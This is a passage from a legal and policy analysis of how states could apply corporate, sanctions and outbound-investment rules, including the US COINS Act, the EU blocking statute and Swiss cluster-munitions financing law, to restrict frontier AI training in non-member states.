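The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* contains a narrower ban of this kind. Americans may not knowingly direct a transaction that they know would be forbidden if an American made it. Someone in Texas who tells a foreign company to buy a stake that Americans may not buy could break the law even though the buyer and the target are both foreign.

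A ban on facilitation is the easiest of these techniques to defend, because it applies only to people with whom the state has an accepted link through nationality or territory. It is also easy to avoid. A group can appoint local managers, give them authority to sign contracts and stop requiring head office approval, so that nobody in A directs the subsidiary's business.

A broader ban on helping would be harder to avoid, particularly for a cloud company. A data centre in N may depend on engineers in A who write its software, repair faults remotely and allocate machines to customers. These engineers all help with customers' training runs, though none of them "directs" one. The drafters would have to decide whether routine maintenance counts as help. If it does, the company would need to know which customers are doing frontier work before its engineers could do their jobs without risking a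 violation.

### Blocking statutes and the Bank Melli case

A blocking statute forbids local companies to obey another state's extraterritorial rules. It can apply to all contracts in advance, whereas a requisition order deals with one at a time. The EU's statute, Regulation 2271/96, lists in an annex the foreign laws it is meant to counter, including several American laws on Iran. Article 4 bars recognition of foreign judgments and administrative decisions that enforce the listed laws, according to Willkie's *European Court of Justice issues judgment interpreting EU Blocking Statute* (2022). Article 5 forbids EU companies to comply with those laws unless the Commission authorises it, and Article 6 gives them a right to compensation.

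The EU Court of Justice first interpreted Article 5 in a dispute between Bank Melli Iran, an Iranian state bank, and Deutsche Telekom, a German telephone company. The United States had put the bank back on its sanctions list in November 2018. These secondary sanctions threaten foreigners with penalties for dealing with a listed person even if the deal has no connection to the United States. Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021) notes that Deutsche Telekom had a subsidiary in the United States, so it had business at risk there.

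On 16 November, less than two weeks after the sanctions returned, Telekom cancelled its contracts with the bank. According to Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions*, Telekom gave no reasons and had no authorisation from the Commission. The bank's German branch could not do business without telephone and internet services. It argued in the German courts that Telekom's only motive was to comply with American sanctions, as Steptoe's *First Court of Justice Judgment to Interpret EU Blocking Statute* recounts.

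A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the services running until the ordinary notice periods ended. Telekom then gave ordinary notice, which the court accepted, and the bank appealed. The appeal court was unsure how much the statute could demand of a company and asked the EU court for guidance. According to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*, the appeal court doubted that the right to compensation or the possibility of an authorisation offset the risk of economic loss, since the Commission granted authorisations sparingly and a mere risk of loss was not enough to obtain one.

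In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 5 of the EU blocking statute broadly. Mondaq's *Locked-In by the EU Blocking Ordinance* interprets the judgment as invalidating any termination "motivated" by a wish to comply with American sanctions. Agence Europe's *EU blocking statute can be invoked in civil proceedings* says more cautiously that a customer can use the statute to cancel a termination under certain conditions. The cautious reading is closer to the judgment, which left the German court to weigh whether continuing the contract would cause Telekom disproportionate losses.

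Telekom was trying to obey a foreign state that had no police powers in Germany, because its American business was under threat, and no European statute could remove that threat. A blocking statute lets the customer sue and makes it more expensive to comply with the foreign state's demands, but the company will still compare what it could lose in each country. The statute would work best against a subsidiary with most of its assets in N, and worst against one that depends on its parent for chips, software and money.

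### How regulating states defend these rules

The main defence of applying a ban to the foreign subsidiaries a company controls is practical, because the company can otherwise escape the ban by registering a new company abroad and moving the work there. The US Treasury justified its investment rules on similar grounds, arguing that American money can speed up the development of military, surveillance and cyber capabilities in ways that harm American security.

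The legal defence starts from the fact that states have never treated a company's place of incorporation as conclusive for every purpose. Perlow notes that in wartime, or when national security is at issue, both the United States and European countries also consider where a company is managed or who its shareholders are. In *Barcelona Traction*, the International Court of Justice described such laws, which states applied to enemy property in the two world wars and justified by necessity.

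A 1981 draft by the American Law Institute, which publishes influential statements of US law, went further. It would have let the United States regulate foreign companies that its nationals substantially own or control, if doing so was reasonable. Reasonableness depended on factors such as where the activity took place, how important the rule was to the state making it, how widely other states accepted the need for it, and how likely it was to conflict with another state's law.

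Perlow applied this test to the pipeline rules for subsidiaries and concluded that they failed because the method was unpopular and untraditional, the motive was less pressing than national security, and the countries where the companies operated objected strongly. *Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, found that Congress had clearly meant export controls to cover foreign subsidiaries. That would settle whether the president had authority under American law, but it would not have persuaded the French government.

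An AI agreement would improve A's position under this test. A would be enforcing a rule that a group of states had adopted, and it would claim a security interest at least as strong as a wartime government's. Parties could also agree in advance not to block each other's rules for subsidiaries, which would prevent a dispute like the one in 1982 among themselves. But N would not have agreed to any of this, so its objection would be as strong as France's was.

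### The cloud subsidiary in N

The subsidiary in N rents its machines to a developer whose training run exceeds the agreed limit. The table applies each technique to two situations, one in which N merely allows the contract and one in which N orders the subsidiary to keep serving the developer.

| Technique | N allows the contract | N orders the subsidiary to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ban | The subsidiary breaks A's law. A can cut off its supplies and seize what it owns in A, but cannot collect a fine in N. | The subsidiary must break one state's law. It will probably obey N, where its machines and staff are. |
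| Parent must take all reasonable steps | The parent must use its votes and any compliance agreement to end the contract. | The parent has complied once it has tried everything reasonable. The run continues. |
| Parent must use best efforts | Much the same, after an argument about whether the contract undermines the ban. | The parent must show that it did not simply let the run continue. |
| Ban on facilitation | Staff in A and citizens of A working in N must not help. Other local staff can carry on. | Help from A still stops, because N cannot compel people in A. Citizens of A in N face conflicting orders. |

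Even without an order from N's government, the subsidiary may be unable to stop serving the developer. The developer could sue in N for performance of the contract, as the buyer of the geophones did in The Hague. If N had a blocking statute, the developer could also argue, like Bank Melli, that the subsidiary was cancelling only to satisfy A. The parent can lower this risk by requiring its subsidiaries to include a clause in every contract that lets them stop serving customers who exceed the agreed limit. It would have to do so early, since N could forbid such clauses once a dispute had begun. A's law could therefore require the clauses from the day the agreement takes effect, instead of judging the parent's efforts afterwards.

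If N issues an order, a ban on facilitation is likely to have the most effect. The French order in 1982 concerned compressors that Dresser-France could make and ship, and the American ban had failed once they were shipped. A cloud company, by contrast, sells a continuing service. If engineers in A stop sending software updates and fixing faults, the data centre may become less useful during a long run, though outsiders cannot easily tell how quickly. A reporting duty like the American one could help by requiring the parent to tell A which of its foreign data centres could operate without support from home. A would then know before a crisis whether withdrawing that support would matter. N would still have the chips, however, and could hire other engineers to run them.

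The parent duties also create a bad incentive, because some parents might welcome an order from N that the subsidiary continue the run. The parent can then tell A that it tried to stop it and failed, while still profiting from the developer's rent. A could weaken this incentive by forbidding the parent to receive income from the contract. It could enforce that rule without N's cooperation because the rule covers payments into A.

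## Direct investment in foreign AI companies

The duties on parent companies apply when a company in A already owns machines in N. An investor in A could also put new money into the developer itself. The US outbound investment rules, which contain the American duty on parents, mainly ban investments of this kind. Since 2 January 2025 they have barred Americans from making certain investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies, and have required them to report certain others to the Treasury.

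President Biden ordered the US outbound investment programme in August 2023 under emergency powers, and Congress wrote it into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) of 18 December 2025. The Treasury proposed new regulations on 22 October 2026, and the Act requires the final version by 13 March 2027. The old regulations apply until the new ones take effect. An agreement on frontier work could copy much of this system, but the Treasury designed it to slow a rival's military progress, and some of its gaps make sense only for that purpose.

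### Who may not invest, and in whom

The ban applies to every "US person", which according to the law firm Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) means US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, entities organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. It therefore covers some people abroad whom the nationality clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not, such as a Brazilian with US permanent residence who works for a fund in London.

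The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) applies only if the target of the investment is a "covered foreign person", meaning it has ties to a "country of concern" and works on a listed technology. China, including Hong Kong and Macau, is currently the only country of concern. The rule treats a company as Chinese if it is organised or based in China, or if Chinese persons own at least half of it.

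A holding company elsewhere can also count if it has a stake in such companies and more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses is attributable to them. An investor therefore can't avoid the rule by buying shares in the Cayman Islands parent of a Beijing laboratory. The spending tests are useful for AI, because a group might earn most of its income from online shopping in other countries and still spend most of its capital on a Chinese AI subsidiary.

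The October 2026 proposal would add companies that a person from a country of concern can direct by contract or other means, regardless of that person's ownership share, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). Neither the existing rules nor the proposal covers a developer without ties to a country of concern, however advanced its models are.

### Which transactions count

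The Treasury's rule covers buying shares or anything that can later turn into shares, such as a convertible note, and the conversion can count as a second transaction. The Treasury considered counting only the purchase, but it would then have had less information about when investors convert. The rule also covers joint ventures with Chinese partners, wherever the venture is located, and some stakes in foreign funds. An American may not build or buy operations in China knowing that this will create a covered company, so an American laboratory could not avoid the ban by opening its own subsidiary there.

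The rule covers a loan only if it gives the lender rights like an owner's, such as a share of the profits or the power to appoint directors. An ordinary lender may take the borrower's shares as security, because the Treasury treats this as an acquisition only if the lender forecloses and takes possession of the shares. The COINS Act keeps this gap for ordinary loans, since its exceptions include bank lending, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

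The Treasury left out ordinary loans because it was targeting investments likely to bring expertise and contacts as well as money, and a bank that lends at interest usually supplies only money. But frontier training is so expensive that money alone matters. If an AI agreement copied the American list, a bank in A could lend the developer in N enough to build a data centre. The drafters would have to add loans to the list, and probably also long leases of chips, which give a developer the same computing power without any investment in the company.

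### Which AI companies count

The current rule divides investments in Chinese AI companies into three groups. Americans may not invest if the company's system is meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or if training it took a very large amount of computation. If the system is meant for other listed uses or its training passed a lower computation threshold, the investment is "notifiable", so the investor can go ahead but must report it within 30 days of completion. The rule does not cover investments in other Chinese AI companies.

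When the Treasury wrote this rule in 2024, it considered covering the whole AI sector but decided against it, because it expected the economic cost to be significantly greater and wanted to leave out systems with purely commercial or civilian uses. Two years later it proposed a ban on covered investments in any Chinese company that develops AI, whatever the system can do. (The proposal uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 requires it, but the definition covers ordinary AI.) The Treasury explained, in a passage Holland & Knight quotes, that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". The National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out that the COINS Act did not require a flat ban. The Act allowed the Treasury to set technical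 limits.

The proposed ban would go well beyond companies that train models. A company that builds a product on someone else's model would count as a developer if the product "enhances or extends" what the model can do. So would a holding company that plans an affiliate's AI work. Only companies that use a ready-made system internally and non-commercially are explicitly exempt. The law firm Torys' *Retooled US Outbound Investment Rules Under The COINS Act* (2026) concludes that the rule would effectively ban American investment in most Chinese AI companies.

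A flat ban is easier for investors to follow, because they don't need to know how much computation a company used. But it would suit an agreement on frontier work badly, because it would stop an investor in A from financing a translation app in N that runs on a model from A. However, the Treasury's doubts about thresholds apply to an AI agreement too, since algorithms keep improving. One compromise would be to ban investment in any company in a non-member state that trains large models, unless it shows its computing records to inspectors the parties trust. Companies that only build on other people's models could still raise money from the parties' investors.

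### What the investor has to find out

The government does not approve deals in advance. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that investors must decide for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the rule. An investor is liable only if it knew the relevant facts, but it counts as knowing a fact if it was aware that the fact was highly probable or if a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed it. To judge this, the Treasury considers the questions the investor asked, the contractual assurances it sought and the databases it checked. Evasive answers from the company are a warning sign, and deliberately avoiding the facts counts against the investor.

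If a fund in A asked the developer in N how much computation its newest model took, and the developer refused to answer, the fund would invest at its own risk under a copy of the American standard. The standard would therefore make private investors collect information that A's officials have no power to demand in N. It would work less well against a developer that lied in its contracts, because a fund that had asked the right questions and checked the answers would have a good defence.

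Under the American rule, the legality of a purchase depends on what the investor knew when it bought. If a fund buys shares in a chatbot company that starts a very large training run a year later, the original purchase remains legal, although buying new shares might not be. An agreement on frontier work would also have to require investors to stop funding the company and perhaps to sell their shares. A forced sale would take no money back from the developer, which keeps what investors paid when it issued the shares. The sale would only end the investor's advice and influence, and the buyer might come from another non-member state.

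An American partner in a foreign fund can comply with the separate ban on knowingly directing forbidden deals by recusing herself from the decision. The proposal would also require her to report notifiable deals that she helps to decide or approve, even as one member of a group. Recusal keeps her judgment out of the deal, but her foreign colleagues can still invest the same amount.

### What the COINS Act changes

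Because of the Act, ending the programme would now effectively need the approval of Congress, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime*, though HSF Kramer notes that the Act expires after seven years. Mondaq's *U.S. Outbound Investment Goes Hypersonic* (2025) reports that the Treasury is to receive $150 million a year for two years. The Act also directs the Treasury to look for deals that investors failed to report. The law firm Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) calls the definitions of the deals "essentially identical" to the old ones.

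The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern, which previously included only China. The Treasury's proposal leaves out Venezuela because Maduro's government no longer exists. American sanctions already block most investment in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, so China remains the main target. The table shows other changes in the proposal.

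| | Current rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Semiconductors (including supercomputers), quantum, AI | Adds hypersonic systems and biotechnology, and covers more semiconductor and quantum work |
| Small deals | No general minimum | Deals of up to $50,000 escape the reporting duty, but not the bans |
| Advice before a deal | No formal procedure | Non-binding feedback, once the main terms are in a binding document |
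| Penalties | Civil and criminal | Civil only |

According to HSF Kramer, the Act also requires a public database of foreign companies that work on the listed technologies. The Treasury does not plan to publish one for now, according to The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Instead, the Treasury could tell particular investors that it suspects a company, and under the proposal, ignoring such a warning would count against them. A public list would make the rule much easier to follow. In an AI agreement, it would also show investors from non-member states which developers the parties considered most advanced.

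### Reports and penalties so far

The Treasury expected 180 investors to file about 318 reports a year. It received roughly 100 in the first 21 months, compared with the 560 or so that the forecast implied. The forecast may have been too high, investors may have stayed away from China, or some may not have reported their investments. The number of reports is not enough to determine which explanation matters most.

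On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not notify the Treasury, which found the deal through its own market monitoring and in July 2026 imposed a $200,000 penalty, the first under its outbound investment programme, according to The National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The investment itself was apparently legal, but The Legal 500's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests that Amidi had to report it because the current rule lists AI for controlling robots. Under the October 2026 proposal, the same investment would probably be illegal.

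Small investors might not report partly because of the cost. The Treasury's estimates imply that each report costs about $11,000 to $26,000 in staff time and record-keeping, or 12% to 28% of what Amidi's fund invested. However, the Treasury found a deal of under $100,000 inside China, so its monitoring can pick up small transactions. By May 2025 it had also begun to question venture capital firms, reportedly including Benchmark over its stake in the AI company Manus, according to Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025).

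The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the deal, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Amidi paid a little over half the maximum. The profit on a large stake in a successful AI company might exceed even twice the purchase price. The Treasury can also order an investor to sell a prohibited stake, which would probably deter such an investor more than a fine because it ends the chance of later gains. The proposal would remove criminal penalties, which would put the American programme below the standard of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires them.

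### Whether other investors would replace the money

The main objection to a capital ban is that other investors will replace the money. A venture fund in A can pay for the same chips as N's government. If enough other people want the developer's shares, the ban changes who earns the profit but has little effect on the research. This is most likely for the most promising developers, which matter most to an AI agreement and may have more willing investors than they need.

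The Treasury replies that American investors bring "intangible benefits", including managerial help, prestige, access to markets, contacts with potential recruits, and easier access to further financing. The financing benefit partly answers the objection, because if other investors follow a well-known fund, losing that fund also reduces the money available to replace it. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, makes the stronger claim that capital can accelerate military capabilities as surely as a transfer of technology can, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

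The Amidi case fits the Treasury's argument fairly well. At the 2025 price in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, $92,478 would buy about three H100 chips. Amidi is the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley accelerator that makes small investments in start-ups and gives them advice and introductions. If the deal helped Noematrix much, it was probably through the advice and introductions.

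The reply is less convincing for a frontier developer that already has experienced managers, hundreds of specialists and customers in many countries. Such a company mainly needs very large sums, which few investors can supply. A ban could therefore slow it if those investors came from the parties, but would achieve little if N had a large sovereign wealth fund. A company can also get intangible help without an investment. Discussing drug companies, The National Law Review reports that the Treasury regards consulting contracts as generally outside the programme, though Holland & Knight notes that contracts to transfer technical knowledge would not qualify for the proposal's exception. An AI agreement that banned investment because of the advice that comes with it would have reason to ban paid advice too.

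Opponents of the American programme also argue that sanctions and export controls can already deal with the risks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). This is a serious point for AI, because a developer that cannot obtain advanced chips gains much less from extra money. But export controls do not stop the developer from spending the money on researchers, or on chips that N makes itself.

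The Treasury has not measured how much the ban slows Chinese companies. In 2024 it estimated the annual cost of reporting and record-keeping at $3.5 million to $8.3 million, but called the security benefit "difficult to quantify". It hoped that investors' reports would show how capital was moving, but it has received far fewer than it expected.

### If all the parties applied the ban

The objection that other investors would replace the lost money is strongest when one country acts alone. Suppose the developer in N could raise $10 billion, with $4 billion from A, $4 billion from other rich states and $2 billion from N. If only A bans investment, the developer can try to raise A's $4 billion from the others. If all the other rich states join the ban, it has $2 billion plus whatever N's government adds. Including the countries with the largest investors would matter more than the number of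 parties, because one big financial centre outside the agreement could undo much of the effect. The COINS Act requires the Treasury to work with allied governments, and Mondaq reported in December 2025 that similar rules seemed to be "gaining traction" among them.

A treaty rule that applied to all non-member states would cover friendly countries and poor ones, whereas the American list contains China and a few states already under sanctions. If the rule banned investment in every non-member's AI companies, as the Treasury now proposes for China, a state without frontier work could lose foreign investment in its ordinary software companies. This would give it a reason to join, but its government might fairly call it coercion. A narrower ban would reduce this harm, but the parties would have to agree on how to identify frontier developers in countries they cannot inspect.

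The parties would need to define investment the same way. If A banned loans and another party did not, a bank from A could lend through an affiliate in that party, unless A's duty on parent companies covered the loan. The American ownership test would also need to change, because it could treat a laboratory in a party as foreign if investors from N owned half of it, even though the party's own law already banned frontier work there. The drafters could exempt companies that do all their AI work inside the parties.

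N would find it harder to defeat an investment ban than a ban that binds foreign subsidiaries. In 1982 France could requisition compressors that were already in a French factory, but N cannot requisition money that investors in A have not sent. It would have to find other investors or pay for the research itself.

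## Passive and indirect investment

The ban on direct investment applies to people who choose a developer and buy a stake in it, which most savers never do. A passive investment gives a financial return but no say in the company. An indirect investment is held through at least one other fund or company, and many investments are both passive and indirect. For example, a pension fund can own part of a foreign developer through an index fund, an offshore fund or a chain of holding companies, and its managers may not know about it.

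The US outbound investment rules leave out most passive holdings. Investors would probably ask for the same treatment in an AI agreement, since checking every share in every fund is expensive. The case for agreeing depends on how much such holdings help a developer.

### What the American rules leave out

The current exceptions, set out in US Treasury's *Excepted transaction* as of May 2025, are broad. Americans may buy any publicly traded security of a Chinese AI company, in any country and any currency, on an exchange or "over the counter" (directly from a dealer). "Security" includes bonds, so by that wording an American could buy a listed convertible bond, although the rules otherwise cover convertible debt.

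Index funds hold every company on a published list, usually in proportion to its size, so neither the saver nor the manager chooses to invest in a particular developer. The US rules make an exception for index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They make no such exception for funds registered abroad, but according to Dechert the Treasury has asked for comments on whether to add one for some of them. An agreement between several states would have to specify from the start which regulators' registration counts.

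The rules treat investments in private funds less generously. If a fund might buy into Chinese AI, a limited partner may commit up to $2 million in total across the fund's investment vehicles. To commit more, the investor needs a binding contractual assurance that the fund won't use the investor's capital for a deal that would be prohibited or notifiable if an American made it. The same terms apply to a fund of funds, which invests in other funds. Its manager can give a reliable assurance only after getting one from every fund below it.

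The rules also except derivatives, contracts whose value follows the price of something else, provided they give no right to acquire the company's shares or assets. A pension fund could, for example, sign a contract with a bank that pays whatever the developer's shares earn. The fund would own nothing in the developer, but the bank would probably buy the shares to cover its risk. Dechert reports that the October 2026 proposal would drop the condition about acquiring shares.

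All these exceptions end if the investor gets more than the standard protections of a minority shareholder. Those protections include a veto over the sale of all the company's assets and a right to buy enough new shares to keep the investor's percentage when the company issues more, but not a board seat. A further exception lets employees accept shares or options as part of their pay, so an American engineer at a Chinese laboratory can become a part-owner without breaking the investment rules.

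The COINS Act adds two exceptions, one of them for very small deals. The Act lets the Treasury Secretary decide what counts as small (Baker McKenzie, *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations*). The Treasury's proposed $50,000 limit would not help anyone investing in a Chinese AI company, because it applies only to notifiable deals and the proposal leaves no notifiable deals in AI.

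The other exception is for banks that underwrite share offerings. An underwriter often buys new shares from the company and resells them to investors, which makes it a part-owner for a short time. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the Act excepts "temporary acquisition of an equity interest" for underwriting, along with payment processing, credit ratings and other routine services. Pillsbury also lists prime brokerage, the package of lending and trading services that banks sell to hedge funds.

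### Why passive holdings escape

As Dechert explains, the exceptions follow from the Treasury's theory that the harm comes mainly from the advice and contacts that accompany American capital. Someone who holds shares in a Chinese company through an index fund supplies neither. The theory also explains why a board seat ends an exception.

It does not explain the exception for underwriters. A well-known bank that sells a company's shares gives the company prestige and introduces it to investors around the world. The Treasury says it wants to keep these benefits, among others, from Chinese developers. The exception makes more sense as relief for American banks.

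Congress has described the problem more broadly than the Treasury's theory does. In the Act, it urged the president to prevent countries of concern from "exploiting U.S. capital", according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the Act as a way to stop the "hard-earned money of American retirees and investors" from building up China's military and economy, Kharon reports. But retirees typically invest through listed shares and registered funds. The Act kept the exception for listed shares, and the Treasury's proposal keeps the exceptions for both, so most retirement investment would remain outside the restrictions.

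An AI agreement that copied these exceptions would be in a similar position. It would aim to slow frontier work in non-member states, and if an index fund's money reaches a developer there, it can pay for chips just as any other investor's money can.

### Buying from the company and buying from another investor

An AI developer receives an investor's money when it issues new shares (the primary market), but when an investor buys existing shares on an exchange (the secondary market), the money goes to the previous owner. This difference matters more to an AI agreement than whether the investor is passive.

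An American who privately buys shares in a Chinese AI company from a former employee may break the American rules, even though the company gets no money from the sale. But if the company is listed, Americans can buy new shares it issues to the public. Banks had been unsure about this, and at the end of 2025 the Treasury clarified that such "follow-on" offerings fall within the exception for listed securities, according to *Updated FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). A rule designed to limit a developer's money would do roughly the opposite. It would ban purchases in the follow-on offering and restrict purchases from the former employee much less.

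If a developer in N were worth $1.3 trillion, the low end of Anthropic's planned valuation, it could raise $13 billion by issuing new shares worth 1% of its value. That would buy about 416,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices, not counting the buildings and electricity to run them. Under exceptions copied from the American ones, pension funds in A could supply all of the money, and banks in A could run the sale.

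Secondary purchases still help a developer indirectly. Demand for existing shares raises their price, which lets the company raise the same amount by issuing fewer shares. The company can also use shares to pay staff or buy smaller companies. Early investors fund start-ups partly because they expect to sell to the public later, and they can invest the proceeds in the next start-up.

A lower share price would probably have little effect on the largest developers. If a listed developer worth $1 trillion wants to raise $10 billion, and a ban on its shares in A and the other parties lowers its price by 10%, it would have to issue new shares equal to about 1.1% of the existing ones instead of 1%. A start-up worth $1 billion that wants to raise $500 million is more exposed, because the same fall in price would raise the figure from 50% to almost 56%. The fall may also be smaller than 10% or may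 not last, since investors from non-member states can buy shares that look cheap.

A ban on new shares and new bonds would get most of the benefit of a ban on all securities without forcing pension funds to sell what they own. An index fund may have to buy shares when a company joins its index or issues more, so it would need permission to depart from the index in those cases. The parties could also ask index providers to leave out frontier developers in non-member states, which would remove the problem for every fund that uses their indexes.

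### Banning named companies' securities

The United States already has one ban that covers the secondary market. The government lists certain Chinese companies with ties to the military or to surveillance technology, and Americans may not buy their publicly traded securities, even from another investor. They also may not buy funds or other securities designed to give exposure to those companies. A manager who wants to sell Americans an index fund that tracks Chinese shares has to leave the listed companies out.

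The securities ban covers listed shares but not private stakes, whereas the outbound rules cover private stakes but not listed shares. If A adopted only one of them, a developer in N could still raise money in the market that rule left out.

A list of names is much easier for investors to follow than a duty to investigate. A broker can block a purchase automatically, and a saver doesn't need to know anything about training runs. The government, however, has to find the right companies and keep the list up to date. The American securities ban does not automatically extend to a listed company's subsidiaries, so a subsidiary can sell its own shares until the government lists it too.

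According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the outbound rules already ban an otherwise notifiable deal if the company is on certain government lists, and the Treasury proposes adding the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The ban would also apply if one of the company's affiliates or subsidiaries were on that list, according to the National Law Review.

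The securities ban shows how companies can replace lost investors. The New York Stock Exchange delisted China Telecom and China Mobile under an early version of the ban, and both later sold new shares in Shanghai. Both are state-owned and have a large stock market at home, so the case is weak evidence about a developer in a small country. It suggests that a ban by one state, even the one with the largest capital market, won't stop a company that its own government and savers are willing to finance.

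### Direct and indirect financing of cluster munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans these weapons and forbids its members to help anyone make them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons. It does not mention investment, so some members have passed their own laws against financing the manufacturers. Switzerland's law is the most useful comparison because it treats direct and indirect financing differently.

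The Swiss War Material Act bans direct financing, which means giving credit, a loan, a gift or something similar to pay for developing, making or acquiring a prohibited weapon. Indirect financing means owning part of a company that makes such weapons, or buying its bonds or other investment products. The Act bans this only if the investor does it to get around the ban on direct financing.

Switzerland's distinction between direct and indirect financing makes sense when cluster munitions are a small part of a large arms manufacturer's business. A pension fund that holds shares in such a company mostly finances other things, while a bank that lends for a cluster munitions factory finances only the weapons. Switzerland can therefore punish the bank and not the pension fund without much inconsistency.

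The Swiss distinction between direct and indirect financing would suit frontier AI less well. If a developer in N does little except train large models, a shareholder who buys new shares pays for training almost as directly as a lender does. But the Swiss definition would treat that purchase as indirect financing, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the investor meant to get around the ban. Few pension funds would have that purpose, and those that did could easily give another reason. The distinction would work better for a conglomerate in N that runs shops and telephone networks and has one AI laboratory. A could let its investors hold the conglomerate's shares while banning loans for its data centres.

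### Following $120 million through a chain

To compare how different rules would treat the pension fund in A from the earlier example, suppose it owns 20% of an offshore fund, which owns 60% of an offshore holding company. The holding company pays the developer in N $1 billion for new shares that give it a 30% stake. The pension fund then indirectly owns 3.6% of the developer (20% × 60% × 30%).

If every owner paid its share, the offshore fund supplied $600 million of the $1 billion, including $120 million from the pension fund. That $120 million would buy about 3,800 H100 chips at the 2025 price. The table shows what A could stop under different rules. The third row assumes that other investors from A own another 35% of the offshore fund.

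| Rule in A | The pension fund's $120 million | The rest of the $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No stakes of 10% or more | Allowed | Allowed |
| Foreign entities at least 50% owned by one investor from A may not invest | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same, adding together all owners from A | Banned | Banned |
| Look-through rule on all money from A | Banned | Money from outside A allowed |
| Foreign funds with a manager in A may not invest | Banned if the manager is in A | Banned if the manager is in A |

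A percentage threshold is the weakest choice because it does not reflect the developer's size. A 3.6% stake in a $1.3 trillion company is worth about $47 billion. A dollar limit, like the $2 million limit for limited partners, works better. The pension fund's contribution would be 60 times that limit.

The 50% tests give all-or-nothing results. If A counts each investor separately, the pension fund's 20% stake is too small to make A responsible for the offshore fund, and the whole payment goes through. If A adds its investors' stakes together, they own 55% of the offshore fund, so the fund counts as A's. The holding company also counts as A's, because the offshore fund owns 60% of it, and it may not buy the shares. A then blocks the whole $1 billion, although its investors supplied only $330 million. If they owned 49% of the offshore fund, A would not block any of the payment.

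The result in the third row also depends on how A treats each layer of ownership. If A multiplied 55% by 60%, it would find that its investors own only 33% of the holding company, and the test would not cover the company. American export rules avoid this by treating a company restricted only because of its owners as a restricted owner of the companies below it, as Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) explains. A would need the same provision, or investors could weaken the test by adding layers.

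The look-through rule matches the agreement's purpose best, since it applies to the money that comes from A. It is also the hardest to comply with, because the pension fund has to learn what the holding company buys, and neither the holding company nor the offshore fund owes A any information. The American rules partly avoid this problem. They cover a limited partner's stake in a foreign fund only if the investor knows that the fund will probably buy into a covered company, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). A pension fund that commits its money before the manager has chosen any investments may not know this.

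Timing can matter as much as percentages. Dechert says that if the pension fund joins after the offshore fund has bought into the developer, the Treasury may treat the pension fund's purchase as an indirect stake in the developer, even if the limited-partner exception would otherwise allow it. The American rules also exempted money that investors had made binding commitments to invest before 2 January 2025. If an AI agreement did the same and took a year to come into force, investors could use that year to sign exempt commitments.

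The contractual assurance has a different weakness because other investors can replace the pension fund's money. Suppose the pension fund insists on an assurance, and the offshore fund excludes the pension fund from the purchase of the developer. The offshore fund still wants to invest $600 million, so its other investors contribute more to this deal and less to the next one, where the pension fund makes up the difference. The pension fund has complied, but the developer still has its $1 billion. An assurance reduces the developer's funding only if the other investors cannot or will not fill the gap, which is more likely when most of them come from states with the same rule.

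The last row of the table avoids most of these difficulties. The American rules treat a fund's investment adviser as its parent, so a foreign fund with an American adviser is a controlled foreign entity even if no American owns any of it. The adviser knows what the fund plans to buy and must take all reasonable steps to prevent a forbidden purchase. Dechert reports that the Treasury is considering whether to treat certain sub-advisers, to whom the main adviser delegates some of the work, the same way. For an agreement on frontier work, a duty on managers would probably block more investment than a duty on pension funds, and far fewer people would need supervision. However, a fund can avoid the duty by hiring a manager in N.

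The parties could also shorten the search by relying on each other. The current rules let the Treasury exempt transactions involving a country that addresses similar risks through its own measures. If the offshore fund were based in another party with the same ban, A could leave the fund to that party's regulator and check only funds based outside the agreement's member countries.

### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

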